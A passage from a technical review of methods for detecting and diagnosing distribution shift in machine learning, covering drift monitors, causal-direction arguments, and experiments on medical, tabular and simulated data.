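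Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, tested it on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. Every 100 frames, the detector compares the model's prediction loss with the recent average and expresses the difference in standard deviations, z. It then updates a running total

S ← max(0, S + z − 0.5)

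and raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. If the loss jumps by three standard deviations and stays there, the alarm comes at the fourth reading.

When Yang doubled gravity, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames later in each of three runs, with no false alarms beforehand. The runs started from the same trained agent, so they are not fully independent. The moving average keeps gradual improvement during training from triggering the alarm, but it could also hide gradual wear.

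After an alarm, the agent discarded most of its old experience and later scored about 200 points more than an agent that kept everything. But knowing that gravity had changed was not enough to choose the right response, because discarding did harm when gravity rose by only half. In that case, the agent that kept its data recovered to a score of about 900, while the one that discarded most of it levelled off at about 716.

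Yang's detector produces one number, so it cannot distinguish a change in gravity from a change in a motor. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, by Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor that can identify some changes. It was trained in a simulator that varied a crane's motor strengths, inertia and payload mass, so that it learned to estimate these quantities from the crane's movements. The monitor then checks a real crane for changes in the estimates and for errors in its predictions.

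Human operators made 240 runs with the crane. In 120 of them one of the three motors slowed down or stopped, in 40 something struck the load or its cable, and 80 were normal. With accurate motion tracking, the monitor's average precision was 0.93, where a random signal would score 0.17. With ordinary cameras it was 0.77, and the best competing method scored 0.61. When a motor was at fault, the monitor identified the faulty motor 93 percent of the time with motion tracking and 88 percent with cameras.

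The two signals detected different changes. The estimates mostly caught motors running at 75 or 50 percent of normal speed, which was within the range varied in training. Collisions showed up mainly as prediction errors, so the monitor can detect changes that the simulator's parameters do not describe. It might also raise false alarms when the crane's normal operating conditions change.

Averaging prediction error over all variables can hide an error that matters. Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, put socks on the rear wheels of a model car. The car slid in corners and its reward fell by about 20 percent, but the average error barely changed. The error for the car's rate of turning had a clear peak. Their system also tracked reward, so it had a second way to detect the problem. A car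 without an observed reward would have needed to check its variables separately.

Prediction errors can also come from gaps in an agent's experience. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in a small grid world where it always walked from left to right through a door. When it later started on the right, their detector flagged the back of the door as new, although the door had not changed. The detector was 49 percent accurate in this test and 91 percent accurate when the agent had trained from both sides. Exploring before deployment therefore helps an agent distinguish a changed world from a part of the world it never learned.

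### Which changes need outside labels

In the table, the label is something the agent wants to predict, such as the next state, a reward or a person's judgement. If the agent observes the label, it already has the labels mentioned in the last column. The third row assumes that the label causes the features, and the fourth that the features cause the label.

| What changed | What the agent can see alone | What it can name | When it needs outside labels or a person |
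|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, P(X) | A new mix of inputs | Which inputs became more common | To check that the old rule still holds, above all for inputs it has never met |
| Label frequencies, P(Y) | A new mix of inputs, if the label affects them and the classes look different enough | The new frequencies, if it assumes that P(X\|Y) is the same | To check that assumption |
| Feature production, P(X\|Y) | Usually a new mix of inputs | A faulty sensor, if it can test the sensor on something known | To rule out a change in label frequencies when it cannot run such a test |
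| Label mechanism, P(Y\|X) | Nothing, unless the label or one of its effects arrives as an observation | The changed link, if it can set the causes and observe the result | Always, if the label is an unobserved reward or judgement |
| A new variable | Prediction errors or a broken independence, if the variable affects something observed | Which links it disturbs, but what it is only if a hypothesis includes it | To identify and measure a variable that no hypothesis includes |
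| Nothing, but the model has the wrong function class | Errors larger than the model predicts, or a fit that changes when it reweights old labelled data | A wrong model, where old and new inputs overlap | To label inputs outside the old range, or to supply a better class of models |

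## Experiments with shifts of known origin

A researcher who deliberately changes one mechanism knows what a monitor should report, and so can test whether practical monitors behave as the proofs predict. These experiments are most useful where the proofs show that detection is possible but not guaranteed, or where a monitor relies on an assumption that the researcher can violate.

### Relabelled and resampled batches

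Nguyen and colleagues built a label-free monitor for TabPFN, the model pretrained on synthetic tables. It works in four steps:

1. Set aside a small "anchor" set of labelled cases from the training distribution.
2. Briefly retrain the model's last layers to get the anchor labels right and, at the same time, to contradict the model's original predictions on a new, unlabelled batch.
3. Record the model's loss on the anchor set.
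4. Raise an alarm if this loss falls in the lowest 5 percent of the losses from 50 calibration runs, which use batches from the training distribution.

If the new batch resembles the anchor set, the two goals conflict, because contradicting the old predictions on the batch also worsens the predictions on the anchor set, and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies in a different region, the model can meet both goals and the anchor loss falls. Nguyen and colleagues prove this only for extreme shifts, and their condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, so the evidence for the monitor is mainly experimental. The false alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7 percent, if the settings are fixed in advance.

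The experiments used ten datasets and two injected shifts. Concept shift was created by permuting the labels of the new batch and leaving its features alone. Label shift was created by resampling the batch towards a skewed mix of classes, which leaves P(X|Y) the same. The table gives the monitor's AUROC, the probability that a shifted batch gets a more alarming score than an unshifted one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

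| Dataset | Label shift | No shift | Concept shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 87.2 |
| PACS | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 96.7 |
| Folktables | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 61.4 |
| Adult Income | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 64.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 91.3 |
| Credit Default | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 66.5 |
| Waterbirds | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 98.2 |
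| UCI Heart | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 52.2 |
| Diabetes Readmission | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 77.3 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 82.7 |

Concept shift cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of the ten datasets the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without a shift. The monitor never receives the new labels, so permuting them could not have affected it, and this half of the experiment mainly checks the set-up. It did reveal a flaw on Covertype, which the researchers sampled class by class. Relabelling the cases therefore slightly changed which inputs entered the batch, and the monitor detected that change.

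The label shift results are more informative, because a change in P(Y) can alter P(X) but may do so too weakly to detect. The monitor scored between 0.92 and 1.00 on seven datasets, but did little better than guessing on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. The classes in those two datasets have very similar features, so even a large change in the class mix barely changes P(X), as with the weak blood marker in the earlier example. The UCI Heart result is hard to interpret, because a quirk in how the dataset was divided gave a score of 0.88 even without any shift. Each figure comes from only two random seeds, so small differences mean little.

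### Alarms without harm

The label shifts that the monitor detected so reliably barely changed the model's accuracy, while the concept shifts that it missed made the model nearly useless. Even when P(Y|X) stays the same, detection and harm can come apart. Let e(x) be the model's chance of being wrong on input x. Its error rate then changes by

Σ [P′(x) − P(x)] e(x)

A large shift among inputs with the same expected error e(x) leaves the model's overall error unchanged, while a small shift towards inputs on which the model often fails can raise it substantially. A monitor without labels can estimate the change in the input distribution, but not e(x).

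Nguyen and colleagues also tested the monitor on 14 datasets that already contained shifts, such as images from a different source. Accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points on seven of them, and they counted those shifts as harmful. With TabPFN, the monitor detected every harmful shift on four datasets, but only 71 percent on UCI Heart, 46 percent on Waterbirds and 19 percent on Camelyon17. It flagged three of the seven benign shifts more than 90 percent of the time. They also varied harm and novelty separately in a simulation. Moving the inputs along the boundary between two classes does no harm, and the monitor rarely flagged a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but it flagged moves of 2.1 and 7.1.

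One remedy is to raise an alarm only if the model's average confidence has also dropped, which uses confidence as an estimate of e(x). In a test on 15 datasets, this raised the share of benign batches without an alarm from 50 to 83 percent, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80 to 77 percent. It did not help on Bank Marketing, where the model became much less confident but lost little accuracy. With an overconfident model, the remedy would suppress alarms about harmful shifts.

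### Naming shifts in medical images

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, tried to identify types of dataset shift without new labels. They resampled public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs to create five kinds of shift. Three changed one thing each: the frequency of the labels, the share of women, or the mix of scanners and source sites. The other two each combined a change in label frequency with one of the other changes.

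Their procedure starts with two tests from *Failing Loudly*, an early study of shift detection. The output test compares the diagnostic model's outputs on the new and reference images, and the feature test compares features that a neural network extracts from them. The two tests detected different shifts. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5 percent of the changes in the share of women. With 250 mammography exams, it detected 25 percent of scanner shifts, while every feature test with a trained network detected at least 80 percent. But the feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts, even with 1,000 images. At that sample size, running both tests detected more than 80 percent of cases for nearly every type of shift.

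Detection also depended on which model supplied the features. Features from the diagnostic model often failed to reveal a change in the share of women, presumably because training a model to find pneumonia does little to preserve other information. Features from networks trained without labels revealed 85 percent of these changes with 250 images.

If the tests find a shift, the procedure tries to name it:

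1. Estimate the new prevalence from the diagnostic model's outputs, on the assumption of label shift.
2. Resample the labelled reference images to match that prevalence.
3. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, report prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, report both prevalence shift and covariate shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

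Resampling changes the numbers of sick and healthy patients but leaves the images within each group unchanged. The method therefore assumes that label shift preserves P(X|Y). The 2024 text mistakenly gives P(Y|X), which the later conference version by Roschewitz and colleagues corrects. In that version, with 500 test images, the procedure correctly identified 91 percent of prevalence shifts, 87 percent of covariate shifts and 75 percent of mixed shifts.

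These rates are high for a method without new labels, but they depend on how much information the images contain. With the binary disease test from the earlier example, the procedure would report prevalence shift even if the real cause was a contaminated batch of test kits, because the resampled reference data would match the new results perfectly in both cases. An image has thousands of pixels, so a new scanner will rarely change the data in exactly the way a prevalence shift would.

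The rules can fail in two other ways. The third step treats a non-significant difference as no difference, so when the test set is small, the procedure can miss a change of scanner that accompanies a change in prevalence. The fourth step fails if the new scanner also alters the diagnostic model's outputs. The outputs then still differ after the resampling, and the procedure reports only covariate shift, even though the prevalence has also changed.

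### Covariate or conditional shift

Roschewitz and colleagues call a change of scanner covariate shift. But if the disease causes the image, P(X|Y) is a causal mechanism, and a different mix of scanners alters it, so the change is conditional shift. Both names can be right, depending on whether the scanner can be identified from the image.

Suppose 20 percent of the patients scanned on each of two scanners have a disease. Scanner A shows a shadow in 90 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones, and scanner B shows one in 70 percent of sick patients and 20 percent of healthy ones. Scanner B's share of the images then rises from 40 to 75 percent. The share of sick patients with a shadow falls from 82 to 75 percent, so P(X|Y) has changed.

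If every image shows which scanner made it, for example by its contrast, a shadow on an image from scanner B means a 47 percent chance of disease both before and after the change. P(Y|X) stays the same, so the change is also a covariate shift. If preprocessing has removed every trace of the scanner, a shadow means a 59 percent chance of disease before the change and 52 percent after. P(Y|X) is different, so importance weighting, the usual correction for covariate shift, would not repair the model.

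The experiments mostly changed the mix of scanners already in the reference data, which is the favourable case. A scanner that no training hospital used could produce images unlike any in the reference data. Those data would not determine P(Y|X) for such images, however the procedure classified the shift.

### Two martingales and a diagnostic rule

If labels arrive, a monitor can check the outcomes as well as the inputs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two conformal test martingales side by side and combines their results to diagnose the shift. The input monitor scores each new case by its distance from its nearest neighbours, and the outcome monitor scores it by how far the label is from the model's prediction. Once the input monitor passes a threshold, the outcome monitor starts to weight the old cases by an estimate of P′(x)/P(x), so that it tests whether the new labels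 fit the old P(Y|X), given the new inputs.

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, which the weights correct |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept shift |

Prinster and colleagues tested the weights on a survey of medical spending. After 500 of 3,000 new cases, they began to favour some inputs over others in a way that made prediction easier. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, although the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower. On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale raised no alarm at a mild corruption that set off the ordinary one, but it did raise an alarm when most of the images were severely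 corrupted.

They also injected concept shifts into three datasets. The weighted monitor took 116 to 190 cases on average to detect them, while a comparable method that tracks how often the intervals miss took 537 to 803. An ordinary martingale was just as fast as the weighted one, so the weights reduce needless alarms but don't speed up detection. They also tested one example of each of the three diagnoses, again on the spending data, and the monitors' average paths over 200 runs followed the rule.

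The rule has no category for label shift, and its diagnosis in that case depends on how well the features separate the classes. When the prevalence in the disease example rises from 20 to 50 percent, positive tests become more common, which sets off the input monitor. A positive test also becomes stronger evidence of disease. The weights cannot correct for this because they are valid only if P(Y|X) stays the same, so the outcome monitor raises an alarm too. The rule then diagnoses extreme covariate shift, although the test works as before and an analyst would only need to re-estimate the prevalence.

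With the weak blood marker, the same rise in prevalence barely changes the positive rate, so the input monitor would probably not raise an alarm for thousands of cases. The chance of disease after a positive result rises from 21 to 51 percent, which the outcome monitor can detect much sooner, so the rule reports concept shift instead. If the features identified the disease perfectly, P(Y|X) would not change at all, the weights would work, and the rule would report mild covariate shift.

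Combinations of shifts cause a similar problem. If a bank tightens its lending criteria because riskier customers have begun to apply, both monitors can raise an alarm. The diagnostic rule then gives the change in applicants as the only cause, even though the lending criteria also changed.

### Two classifiers that guess the period

Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, measures the change in P(Y|X) directly. The analyst pools equal numbers of labelled old and new cases and lets Z record which dataset each case came from. One classifier then guesses Z from the features, and another guesses it from the features and the label. If the label does not improve the guess, P(Y|X) is the same in both datasets wherever their inputs overlap. The underlying identity is

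I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is zero under covariate shift, however large. Its estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses on held-out cases.

Oda compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets with constructed shifts. The two-classifier method scored every concept shift above every covariate shift. Methods that compare only inputs ranked covariate shifts above concept shifts, as expected. Methods that train a model on each dataset and test it on the other made more mistakes than the two-classifier method, because a model can fail on unfamiliar inputs even if P(Y|X) has not changed. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the same mutual information also ranked these pairs perfectly, but it did no better than chance in a separate test with 256 features.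 The two-classifier method worked in that test after Oda switched to more powerful classifiers.

In another test, Oda swapped the labels of two similar classes of forest cover in a region containing 22 percent of the Covertype cases. The inputs stayed the same, so no input monitor could detect the change. The estimate that used labels was nine standard errors from zero.

As with the KL divergence, the split matches the causal mechanisms only when the features cause the label. In an anticausal problem, the analyst can instead compare a classifier that uses only the label with one that uses both the label and the features. Under label shift, I(Z; Y) then accounts for the whole difference between the distributions, and I(Z; X|Y) is zero.

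The method has two other limits. First, the total can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, which it reaches when the dataset can be identified with certainty. If the features alone nearly identify it, the label can add almost nothing, and a small I(Z; Y|X) no longer suggests that the rule is unchanged. Second, a poor classifier can produce a false signal. Oda constructed a covariate shift in the spread of the inputs, which a linear classifier could not recognise from the features, although the label helped. The estimate was 0.024 when the true value was zero, and flexible classifiers removed the error.

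*What Changed?* turns the two-classifier method into a monitor for data streams and compares it with other monitors. Each test stream had 20,000 cases, with an abrupt concept shift, a subtler concept shift, a covariate shift or no change in the middle. There were ten runs of each. The two-classifier monitor detected every shift 500 to 1,650 cases after it occurred, identified its type correctly and raised no false alarms. With only 40 runs, this result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9 percent. Monitors of prediction error also raised alarms under covariate shift, when the rule relating inputs to labels had not changed.

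The re-implementation of WATCH used in the comparison may not match the original in every detail. It detected the abrupt concept shift within 34 to 51 cases, far sooner than the two-classifier monitor, but missed three of five subtler concept shifts.

Identifying the type of shift saved labels, because retraining helped much less after the covariate shift than after the abrupt concept shift. Retraining raised accuracy from 60 to 86 percent after the concept shift, but after the covariate shift it used 2,000 labels to gain 0.2 points. Delaying the labels by 1,000 cases delayed the monitor's detection of concept shift by the same amount and did not affect its detection of covariate shift.

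The paper also used INSECTS, a benchmark of insect recordings in which the experimenters controlled the temperature. Every documented change in the stream raised both I(Z; X) and I(Z; Y|X). If the species determines the recorded signal and the temperature alters that signal, a change in P(X|Y) alone could produce both increases, so they need not mean that two mechanisms changed.

### Changes in simulated graphs

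Barboza and colleagues used their simulator, CaDrift, to change individual mechanisms in three causal graphs. Every 2,000 cases, they restored the original graph and then altered one part of it. They measured how far the inputs moved, how much P(Y|X) changed, as estimated by logistic regression, and how much accuracy a decision tree lost while learning from the stream.

| What changed | Inputs | Estimated P(Y\|X) | Loss of accuracy |
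|---|---|---|---|
| A variable with no causes in the graph | Changed | Changed | Low to moderate |
| The mechanism of a variable with causes | Changed | Changed | Moderate to high |
| A confounder | Changed | Changed | Moderate |
| The label's mechanism | No change | Changed | Moderate to high |
| The arrows | Varied | Varied | Varied |

Barboza and colleagues conclude that each type of change has a characteristic signature, though they acknowledge that a signature does not necessarily identify the mechanism that changed. The top three rows of the table differ only in the loss of accuracy, and the ranges of those losses overlap.

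The top row also shows an unexpected change in the estimated P(Y|X). If an observed variable with no causes changes its distribution, P(Y|X) should stay the same, because that variable's factor appears in both P(X, Y) and P(X) and cancels in their ratio. The estimated change is probably a result of misspecification. Logistic regression separates classes with straight boundaries, while the simulator can produce boundaries with bends, so the best straight boundary moves when the input distribution changes.

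In the linear simulations for one graph, changing the label's mechanism hardly reduced accuracy, because some features were effects of the label and the decision tree could still predict the new labels from them. Accuracy dropped sharply only when the researchers removed the arrow from the label to one of these effects. A team that monitored only accuracy would have missed the change to the label's mechanism.

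Barboza and colleagues also changed two mechanisms in a graph at once. When they changed the label's mechanism along with that of a variable with no causes, the inputs and the estimated P(Y|X) both changed, and accuracy fell further than with either change alone. They take this as evidence that the signatures remain when changes are combined. But their table shows the same pattern when only the mechanism of another variable changed, so someone who had not designed the experiment could not tell from these measures whether one mechanism had changed or two.

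### Frequencies and combinations

Researchers choose which shifts to inject, so their results do not measure how often each kind occurs in practice. That frequency affects how far a user can trust a diagnosis. Suppose a procedure correctly identifies 91 percent of prevalence shifts and misclassifies 10 percent of covariate shifts as prevalence shifts. If the two kinds are equally common, a diagnosis of prevalence shift is correct 90 percent of the time. If covariate shifts are 19 times as common, it is correct only 32 percent of the time.

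Experiments also cover few combinations of changes. With ten mechanisms, there are 1,023 possible sets of changed mechanisms, even before considering how much each one changes. Results for single changes do not show whether combinations are detectable, because two detectable changes can cancel out. In the disease example, suppose prevalence rises from 20 to 40 percent, which alone would raise the share of positive tests from 34 to 48 percent. Suppose a new variant also reduces the share of sick patients who test positive from 90 to 55 percent, which alone would lower the share of positive tests to 27 percent. Together, the two changes leave that share at exactly 34 percent. An input monitor that could detect either change alone would miss both, while the error rate from trusting the test rises from 18 to 30 percent.

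## Shifts in real datasets and deployed systems

In the experiments with injected shifts, researchers changed chosen mechanisms and left the others alone, so the independent mechanisms assumption held by design. It may not hold for data from hospitals, banks or markets. One test of the assumption on such data involves no shift.

### Unlabelled data and causal direction

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of P(X), which improves the prediction rule only if P(X) contains information about P(Y|X).

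In an anticausal problem, the input distribution P(X) usually contains information about how labels relate to inputs. If two species of flower have petals of different lengths, the petals form two clusters even without labels, and the best boundary between the species probably runs through the gap. In a causal problem, independent mechanisms imply that P(X) contains no such information. For example, a bank's income threshold for loans need not fall in a gap between groups of applicants. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore predicted in 2012 that unlabelled inputs would help in anticausal or confounded problems but not in causal ones.

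They checked this against the published results of three earlier studies, after sorting the datasets by causal direction.

| Datasets | Comparison | Causal datasets | Anticausal or confounded datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 benchmarks | 11 semi-supervised methods against two ordinary classifiers | No significant gain on the only one | Gains on most |
| 26 from the UCI repository | Six classifiers with and without self-training on unlabelled cases | No significant gain on any of the 3 | Gains on several |
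| 31 regression datasets | Least squares with and without unlabelled cases | Little gain on most of the 9 (p = 0.6523) | Lower error on all 7 (p = 0.0156) |

The p-value of 0.0156 is the smallest the test can give with seven datasets, since 2/2⁷ = 0.0156. The evidence from causal datasets is weaker, because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a modest gain. Only 13 of the 65 datasets in the table counted as causal. Schölkopf and colleagues also did not directly test the difference between the two groups, which is what the prediction is about.

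They describe their sorting as subjective. They counted a dataset as anticausal or confounded if at least one feature was an effect of the label or shared a hidden cause with it, and as causal if they believed that the features mainly caused the label. They sorted the regression datasets before analysing the results, which reduces the risk of bias, and set aside 15 of the 31 as unclear.

Even with perfect sorting, the prediction could fail for a reason unrelated to independence. The best straight-line fit to y = x² depends on the distribution of x, so unlabelled inputs can improve the fit in a causal problem even though they contain no information about the curve.

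These results also test only half of the independent mechanisms assumption, namely that one mechanism gives no information about another. Identifying which kind of shift occurred depends more on the other half, that one mechanism can change while the rest stay the same.

### Language data

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, extended the test to language. They usually treat whichever came first, the text or the label, as the cause. A reviewer's opinion shapes the wording of a review, so predicting sentiment from the text is anticausal. A linguist reads a sentence before labelling its grammar, so predicting those labels from the sentence is causal.

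The causal direction can depend on how people collected the data. For SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators started from a piece of text and wrote a question about it. For Natural Questions, they started from a search query and looked for an answer. The same model therefore predicts in the anticausal direction on SQuAD and in the causal direction on Natural Questions.

Jin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 published findings on semi-supervised learning and 30 on domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new setting. If causal mechanisms are independent, unlabelled text should help more in anticausal tasks, and adapting to new inputs should be easier in causal ones. The findings were consistent with both predictions.

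However, sentiment prediction and grammatical tagging differ in much more than causal direction, so different results on the two tasks could have other explanations. Machine translation offers a fairer comparison, because either language in a pair can be the original or the translation. Jin and colleagues cite studies in which the benefit of unlabelled data depended on which language the sentences were originally written in. They also point out that a teacher may adapt a question to the pupil who will answer it, which makes independence doubtful.

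*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats the conclusion that causal direction is a useful guide to whether these methods will work, and recommends recording it when collecting language data. It relies on the same evidence, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Which shifts occur in tables

WhyShift, a benchmark that Liu and colleagues released in 2023, drew attention to changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains that people label images consistently, so most shifts in image data are changes in P(X). Tables, however, often leave out variables that affect the outcome, so P(Y|X) changes whenever those variables do. The paper examines 7,650 shifts between places in census data on income, mobility and public health insurance, and warns that data from one place may reveal little about P(Y|X) in another.

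If this diagnosis is right, the common shifts in tabular data include the kind that input monitors can miss. Predictors built on causal features would also have a problem, because P(Y|X) is invariant across places only if X includes every direct cause of Y that varies between them.

### Do causal features predict better?

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests causal predictors on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset has natural domains, such as regions or groups of people. Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the features into sets, then trained about 42,000 models on some domains and tested them on others.

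For diabetes, they counted education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causal. They called obesity and exercise only "arguably causal", because a diagnosis can also change how people live. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as anticausal, since diabetes makes both more likely.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common label. Models with all features also lost significantly less accuracy in new domains in seven tasks. The causal models lost less only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the same label for nearly everyone.

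Anticausal features alone predicted poorly, and they did extremely badly in new domains in two of the five tasks that had them. Adding them to the causal features still improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. Invariant risk minimisation and related methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

To check whether they had sorted any features wrongly, Nastl and Hardt added or removed one feature at a time, and also tried 500 random subsets per task. Leaving out features improved accuracy in the new domain on only one task, which was to predict whether pupils would answer a question correctly. The feature left out was the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

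They stress that none of this contradicts the theory. A predictor that uses all direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the features may change without limit and the label's mechanism stays the same. Real domains may differ too little for the worst case to matter, or the label's mechanism may also change between them. They point out that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

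They also suggest that using everything works because, if domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, but not when they depend on the label. In the disease example, when prevalence is 20 percent, the chance of disease after a positive test is 53 percent, so the best prediction is "sick". At 10 percent prevalence, the chance is 33 percent and the best prediction is "healthy".

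### Hidden causes and their proxies

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of using all features to hidden confounding. When an unrecorded variable affects both the features and the label, a change in its distribution can change P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) at once.

Suppose growing up poor makes people more likely to be out of work and more likely to receive a benefit. Among people who grew up poor, 80 percent are out of work, and the benefit goes to 70 percent of those out of work and 50 percent of those with jobs. Among everyone else, 20 percent are out of work, and the benefit goes to 30 percent of those out of work and 10 percent of those with jobs. These rates are the same in two states, but the states differ in the share of people who grew up poor, which nobody recorded.

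| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Grew up in poverty (unrecorded) | 20% | 60% |
| Out of work | 32% | 56% |
| Receive the benefit | 24% | 45% |
| Receive it, among people out of work | 50% | 64% |
| Receive it, among people with jobs | 12% | 21% |
| Out of work, among recipients | 66% | 80% |

An analyst who sees only employment and benefits might conclude that several mechanisms changed. An analyst who sees only employment in the second state might assume covariate shift and estimate that 33 percent of people there receive the benefit, when the true figure is 45 percent.

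A feature that does not affect the benefit can reduce this error and make predictions more stable by serving as a proxy for childhood poverty. Suppose the neighbourhood where someone grew up correctly indicates childhood poverty for 90 percent of people. Among people out of work, a model trained in the first state without this feature predicts a rate 14 points too low in the second state. With the feature, the average shortfall is about 5 points.

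In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome increased with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data predicted that the outcome would decrease as the feature increased. Methods designed to find invariant relations also produced the wrong direction. Adding summaries of each environment, such as the feature's average, corrected it.

They also report evidence that hidden confounding is common in real tabular benchmarks. Their account predicts that P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) both differ between environments, but separate changes to several mechanisms could also make both differ. The dense-shift account in the earlier discussion of wrong models would predict this pattern too.

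In medical diagnosis, a disease Y often alters a signal X, such as a heart recording, while a patient characteristic V, such as body mass index, affects both. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) shows that if V becomes more common and the other mechanisms stay the same, P(Y|X, V) does not change but P(Y|X) generally does. In one simulation, 40 percent of the training patients had V. A model that ignored V did worse than guessing once more than 80 percent of patients had it, while a model that included V stayed as accurate as possible.

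Many diagnostic models use only the signal, even when the dataset records age and body mass. But Blaas and colleagues find that adding such variables (V) can make a model less robust if they are merely correlated with the disease and that correlation changes.

### When causal knowledge helps

The causal features should predict better if a shift is an intervention on the other features. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) simulated this with smoking and lung cancer, training models on one observational study and testing them on another and on a randomised trial. The model with all features did slightly better in the observational study, while the causal model did better in the trial, where randomisation had broken the usual links between smoking and the other variables.

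Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why invariant predictors underperform on realistic benchmarks: the available data often don't identify the invariant features, and even those features may predict weakly in the new setting. They propose using causal knowledge to list candidate sets of features, training a model on each set with plentiful old data, and choosing among the models with a few labelled cases from the new setting.

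Their example is a model that predicts skin cancer from either two causes of the disease or those causes plus a symptom that may look different in the new population. Including the symptom improves the predictions if it looks the same there, but the model should leave it out if it looks different.

The number of new labels needed to choose among the candidates depends on the margin, the difference between their errors in the new setting. For linear models, Kostin and colleagues prove that a margin of about log(M)/n is enough to benefit from the best of M candidates with n new labels, provided that the old data are plentiful and the input shift is not too extreme. They also prove that no method can reliably exploit much smaller margins. Large shifts usually produce large margins, so causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large.

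In the earlier two-feature example, suppose the variance of the noise in X₂, the effect of Y, rises from 1 to 4. The predictor that uses only the cause then has an error of 1, and the one that also uses X₂ has an error of 1.25. About 260 labelled cases are enough for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the variance rises to 9, the errors are 1 and 2.5, and about 24 cases are enough.

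### What the accuracy results imply for detection

Nastl and Hardt's results are consistent with the proofs about which changes appear in the inputs, because those proofs hold whether or not a causal predictor is accurate. In the two-feature example, the invariant predictor was the less accurate one in the baseline even though every causal assumption held.

The results do matter for identifying which mechanism changed. An analyst who takes a rise in a causal model's error as a sign that the label mechanism changed assumes that the model includes all the relevant causes. The tabular studies suggest that this assumption often fails.

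Accuracy can also fall when P(Y|X) stays the same, as in the earlier example with young and old patients. Many of the causal models in the study gave nearly every case the same label. Such a model becomes less accurate whenever that label becomes rarer, for any reason, so a drop in its accuracy is weak evidence about which mechanism changed.

Attribution methods need a causal graph, which could rarely be learned from data alone. Nastl and Hardt ran invariant causal prediction on six tasks, and it returned a cause in only one. Another standard algorithm returned causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it returned the number of weeks worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause of it.

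A shift in a hidden confounder is often easier to detect than pure concept shift because it usually changes the inputs too. In the benefits example, the share of people out of work rose from 32 to 56 percent, so an input monitor would raise an alarm, but it couldn't show that the rule had also changed.

### Shifts with a documented cause

Some real shifts have a known origin because an institution recorded the change. Butler and colleagues describe how the definition of sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. When a hospital adopts the new criteria, its patients' measurements need not change, but some patients with the same measurements get a different label. This is concept shift with no change in the inputs, so no label-free monitor can detect it, though anyone who reads the new guideline will know about it.

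COVID-19 had no ICD-10 diagnosis code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A model trained on those records would have learned from labels that mixed different diseases. Introducing the code changed only the labels, although the new illness could change the inputs.

More sensitive tests can make outcomes appear to improve when nobody's health has changed, an effect known in oncology as the Will Rogers phenomenon. Suppose 90 of 100 patients diagnosed with stage I cancer survive, as do 40 of 100 diagnosed with stage II. A new scan shows that 20 of the stage I patients, 12 of whom survive, really have stage II. Reclassifying them raises survival from 90 to 97.5 percent in stage I and from 40 to 43 percent in stage II. The same 130 people survive, but P(X) and P(Y|X) both change for a model that uses the recorded stage.

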